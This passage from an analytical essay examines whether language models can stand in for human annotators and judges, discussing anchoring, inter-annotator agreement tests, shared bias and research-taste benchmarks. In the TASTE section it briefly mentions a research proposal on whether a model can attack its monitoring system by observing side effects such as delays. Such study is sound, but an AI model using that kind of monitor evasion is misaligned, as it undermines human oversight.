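Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges here. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because it depends on one reviewer who may have been lenient. The reviewer chose "full support" for half of the disputed pairs, while the assessors had chosen "no support" for 47 per cent of them. A lenient reviewer would often side with GPT-4o, which was also more generous than the assessors, even if both readings were reasonable. The sample contained no pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors agreed, so we can't check how the reviewer's standard compared with theirs. The kappas are also low partly by design, because the two labels always differed and the reviewer could match at most one.

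Another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.46. This adds little evidence that GPT-4o was right, because models can share tendencies, and both labelled about half of the disputed pairs "partial support". GPT-4o is now an old model and its match rates are out of date, but the labels still contain the assessors' mistakes.

### Errors that two people had agreed on

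Agreement between careful people doesn't rule out such mistakes. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (Alashwali and Alhuzali, 2026) checked 100 shopping sites against Saudi Arabia's data protection law. Two experienced researchers looked for four things in each privacy policy: how long the company keeps personal data, the right to have data destroyed, the right to a copy, and a way to complain.

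The researchers labelled nine sites together and the other 91 separately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 across the four questions. After each batch of about ten sites, they met and discussed every difference, rereading the policy when necessary, until they agreed on all the answers. GPT-5 then answered the same questions from the policy text and agreed with the researchers more than 80 per cent of the time on three of the four.

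When the researchers examined the discrepancies, they found and corrected errors of their own. GPT-5 had done better on some very long policies, and on policies with no sections or with misleading headings. Someone skimming for a heading about complaints can easily miss a complaints procedure under "Contact us", and a second person skimming the same way will miss it too.

This review wasn't blind, since the researchers compared GPT-5's reasoning with their own, and it covered only answers that differed. Some differences may also have arisen because GPT-5 received all the text on the saved page, including headers and footers that weren't part of the policy.

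Correcting only the mismatches also biases the model's score upwards. Suppose a model matches the human answers on 82 of 100 policies, and a review of the other 18 finds that the model was right on 6. Its measured accuracy rises to 88 per cent. But if the model and the people were both wrong on 4 of the 82 matches, its true accuracy is 84 per cent. Alashwali and Alhuzali scored GPT-5 against the corrected answers, so their figures may have this bias, although the corrections made the answers more accurate.

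### When people see the model's answer first

The Saudi researchers settled on their own answers before running GPT-5. Many teams instead ask people to check labels that a model has suggested. This can lead to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees. The assessors who edited GPT-4o's labels at TREC may have anchored on them, but the change of topics makes it hard to tell.

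Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested anchoring with the same texts in every condition. They used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. The scheme had 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and an excerpt could have several or none. Five crowd workers labelled each excerpt in each of four conditions:

- without any suggestions
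- with a list of GPT-4's suggested labels under the text
- with the same list, described as coming from AI
- with GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the form

Another group saw a list of suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers repeated part of the experiment with conversations from Boston. In all, 410 people took part.

A majority of workers chose 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned when they saw no suggestions, and between 81 and 87 per cent when they did. All five workers chose 8 per cent of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38 per cent when the labels were highlighted on the form. The researchers then used the majority votes as reference labels to score the models that had made the suggestions.

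| Reference labels | GPT-4's F1 | Llama's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| From workers who saw no suggestions | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| From workers who saw a list of that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The models' answers were the same in both rows, so the whole increase comes from the change in reference labels. For one label about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The dataset's content also changed. Workers without suggestions found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while workers with GPT-4's list found them in 19. Workers with suggestions reported more confidence but didn't work faster, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

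Another possible explanation besides anchoring is that the suggestions drew attention to labels that really applied, since people often overlook categories in a long list. The scores fit this explanation. If both models had an F1 of 0.79 against one true set of labels and made independent errors, their F1 against each other would be about 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.62, which is what Schroeder and colleagues found. A better test would be to score GPT-4 against labels from the workers who saw Llama's suggestions. If both sets of suggestions had led workers to the correct labels, GPT-4 should score about as well against those labels as against the ones from workers who saw its own suggestions.

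Whichever explanation is right, a team can't use such labels to measure the model that suggested them. Agreement between annotators isn't a reliable check either, because people who see the same suggestions will agree more even if the suggestions are poor. Schroeder and colleagues point out that crowd workers may be especially easy to influence and that the study's task was deliberately ambiguous, so experts might be better at resisting bad suggestions.

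Workers found the suggested labels about as helpful when told that they came from AI, and their majority vote still matched more than 80 per cent of the suggestions. Hiding a label's source is therefore not enough to make a review fair. Reviewers should record their own answer before they see anyone else's.

### Testing the model as one more assessor

Because rereading every disputed item takes a lot of time, some researchers instead check whether a model disagrees with people more than people disagree with each other. In the alternative annotator test (Calderon et al., 2025), several people label the same items. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the rest of the group at least as well as that person does, allowing for a small margin.

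This test requires the same people to label every item, which many projects can't arrange. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, each item had labels from only five of the ten professional assessors. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to such data. Of its 20 datasets, 11 didn't meet the older tests' requirements.

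The extended test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, with some items appearing more than once. It picks three human labels for each item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for them, αₕ. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label and calculates alpha again, αₘ. The model passes if

αₘ − αₕ + 0.1(1 − αₕ) > 0

in at least 95 per cent of the samples. The last term on the left is the margin, and it allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. If people have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed group needs more than 0.56.

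Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data with known answers. With 100 items, it accepted 88 per cent of the models that made fewer errors than people, and under 5 per cent of those that made more. In simulations where every person labelled every item, it accepted more of the better models than the original test did, with the same rate of false acceptances.

They then tested 18 language models on the 20 real datasets, though not every model could handle every kind of data. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. This rose to 95 when they counted each model's best result from up to five prompting methods, but the extra attempts also gave models more chances to pass by luck. Results varied widely by task, with every model passing on a set of restaurant reviews and none passing on a dataset about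 loneliness. On the loneliness dataset, alpha was 0.90 among people and 0.61 for the best mixed group.

One dataset of small photographs had independent correct answers. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person on those images, 8 passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works on a task with clear answers and accurate assessors.

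The test works less well when people hardly agree. If a random label replaces one of three human labels, only one of the three pairs still compares two people, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. If alpha was below about 0.13, that drop is smaller than the margin, so random labels could pass. In the simulations, random labels began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

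*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* takes a similar approach without a formal pass mark. The three doctoral students who wrote it took yes-or-no questions from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text is about taxes. They labelled 100 texts for each study without discussing them, and 13 language models followed the same written instructions.

| | Agreement among the three people (alpha) | Agreement between people and models, except the oldest |
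|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Models also disagreed with each other more on texts that human coders disagreed about. In one study, clearer instructions raised agreement among the human coders from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models improved too. The paper infers that people and models struggle with the same ambiguities, and that quality alone gives little reason to prefer attentive human coders to models.

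The best evidence for shared ambiguity is that the clearer instructions helped both people and models. The drop in the models' agreement on ambiguous texts is weaker evidence. The reference label for those texts is always a two-to-one majority, so some drop would occur anyway, as it did on the disputed OPP-115 segments.

The human standard was also fairly low, because the students had no training on the tasks and no practice round. As the paper acknowledges, a trained team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, helped write the instructions. This could have favoured the models, although the main results held in three studies with the original instructions.

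### Does agreeing like a person mean being right?

All of these tests use human agreement as the standard, so they can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose a guideline suggests the wrong answer for 15 per cent of items and the assessors follow it, but 5 per cent of all their answers are slips. Any two of them agree on about 90 per cent of items, but each is right on only about 82 per cent.

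| | True accuracy | Agreement with each assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the misleading guideline | 82% | 90% |
| Model that ignores it | 95% | 78% |

The first model behaves exactly like another assessor and would pass, given enough items. The second model would fail even though it is far more accurate. If yes and no are equally common, the second model would lower alpha from 0.81 to about 0.65, well beyond the margin of 0.02.

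Omar and colleagues also simulated a bias that people and the model shared. The test still rejected nearly all the models that made more errors than people, but the researchers describe shared bias as a limitation of any test based on human labels. Passing shows that a model can replace a person without making the labels much less consistent. It doesn't show that the model is usually right unless the people were usually right.

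In 49 of the 71 passing combinations, the model raised agreement. Omar and colleagues suggest that such a model may be better than hiring another person, but it may just be good at predicting the majority. Suppose 80 per cent of people would say yes to half of the questions and 80 per cent would say no to the other half. Three random people have an alpha of 0.36 on average. Replacing one of them with a model that always gives the majority answer raises alpha to 0.52, but the model never gives the minority view. This is fine if the goal is to find the usual answer, but not if it is to show the range of opinion, for which Omar and colleagues offer a version of the test that also fails models for raising agreement too much.

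### Judging research proposals

Outside evidence can sometimes settle whether the model or the human label is right. The photographs had known answers, and a privacy policy either gives a retention period or doesn't. Many other judgments can be checked only against people's opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark for one such judgment, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals.

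Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. One was about whether a model can attack its monitoring system more effectively if it can observe side effects such as delays. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each group of three. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher reported strong confidence and gave scores at least two points apart, and used that researcher's preference as the reference label.

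The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 per cent of these labels. The other models all scored close enough to 50 per cent that chance could explain their results. The researchers' own accuracy was an estimated 77 per cent, based on scores from people who hadn't discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the label. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. They think this slightly underestimates human agreement, because people use the scale differently.

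The 77 per cent measures how often the researchers agreed, and nobody knows how often they were right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and the researchers' errors are independent. Two people who are each right 87 per cent of the time would then agree on 77 per cent of pairs. A perfect judge would score only 87 per cent on the benchmark, and Fable 5's score of 60 per cent would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64 per cent. The gap between the researchers and Fable 5 would then be 23 points in true accuracy, compared with 17 points in the benchmark figures. But if the researchers share a preference for certain kinds of project, they could agree this often and be right much less often.

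The sample is also small. The human figure comes from 85 pairs, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 68 to 86. Fable 5's runs from about 50 to 70. The real uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. The researchers probably predicted each other better than Fable 5 predicted them, but the size of the difference is very unclear.

The human figure also applies only to pairs on which someone had a strong preference. Before discussion, and counting preferences of any strength, researchers agreed with one another's preferences 53 per cent of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 used little computation and couldn't search the web. Ten minutes is little time to work out whether an experiment would succeed, though it may be enough to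 form a firm opinion.

Some of the models' failures don't depend on whose taste is right. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs it affected most, a gain of only about three pairs.

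The lowest score Baig and colleagues report is about 41 per cent, which they call no better than chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. A score well below 40 would be more interesting, because the model would have to detect the researchers' preferences and choose the opposite. That would count as failure on the benchmark, which cannot show whether the model's judgement or the researchers' is worse.

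An experiment can show this for some research decisions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This doesn't contradict the results on TASTE, because choosing experiments for a set problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals. But a model in TasteVal could choose an experiment that every expert would have rejected and still score better than they did.
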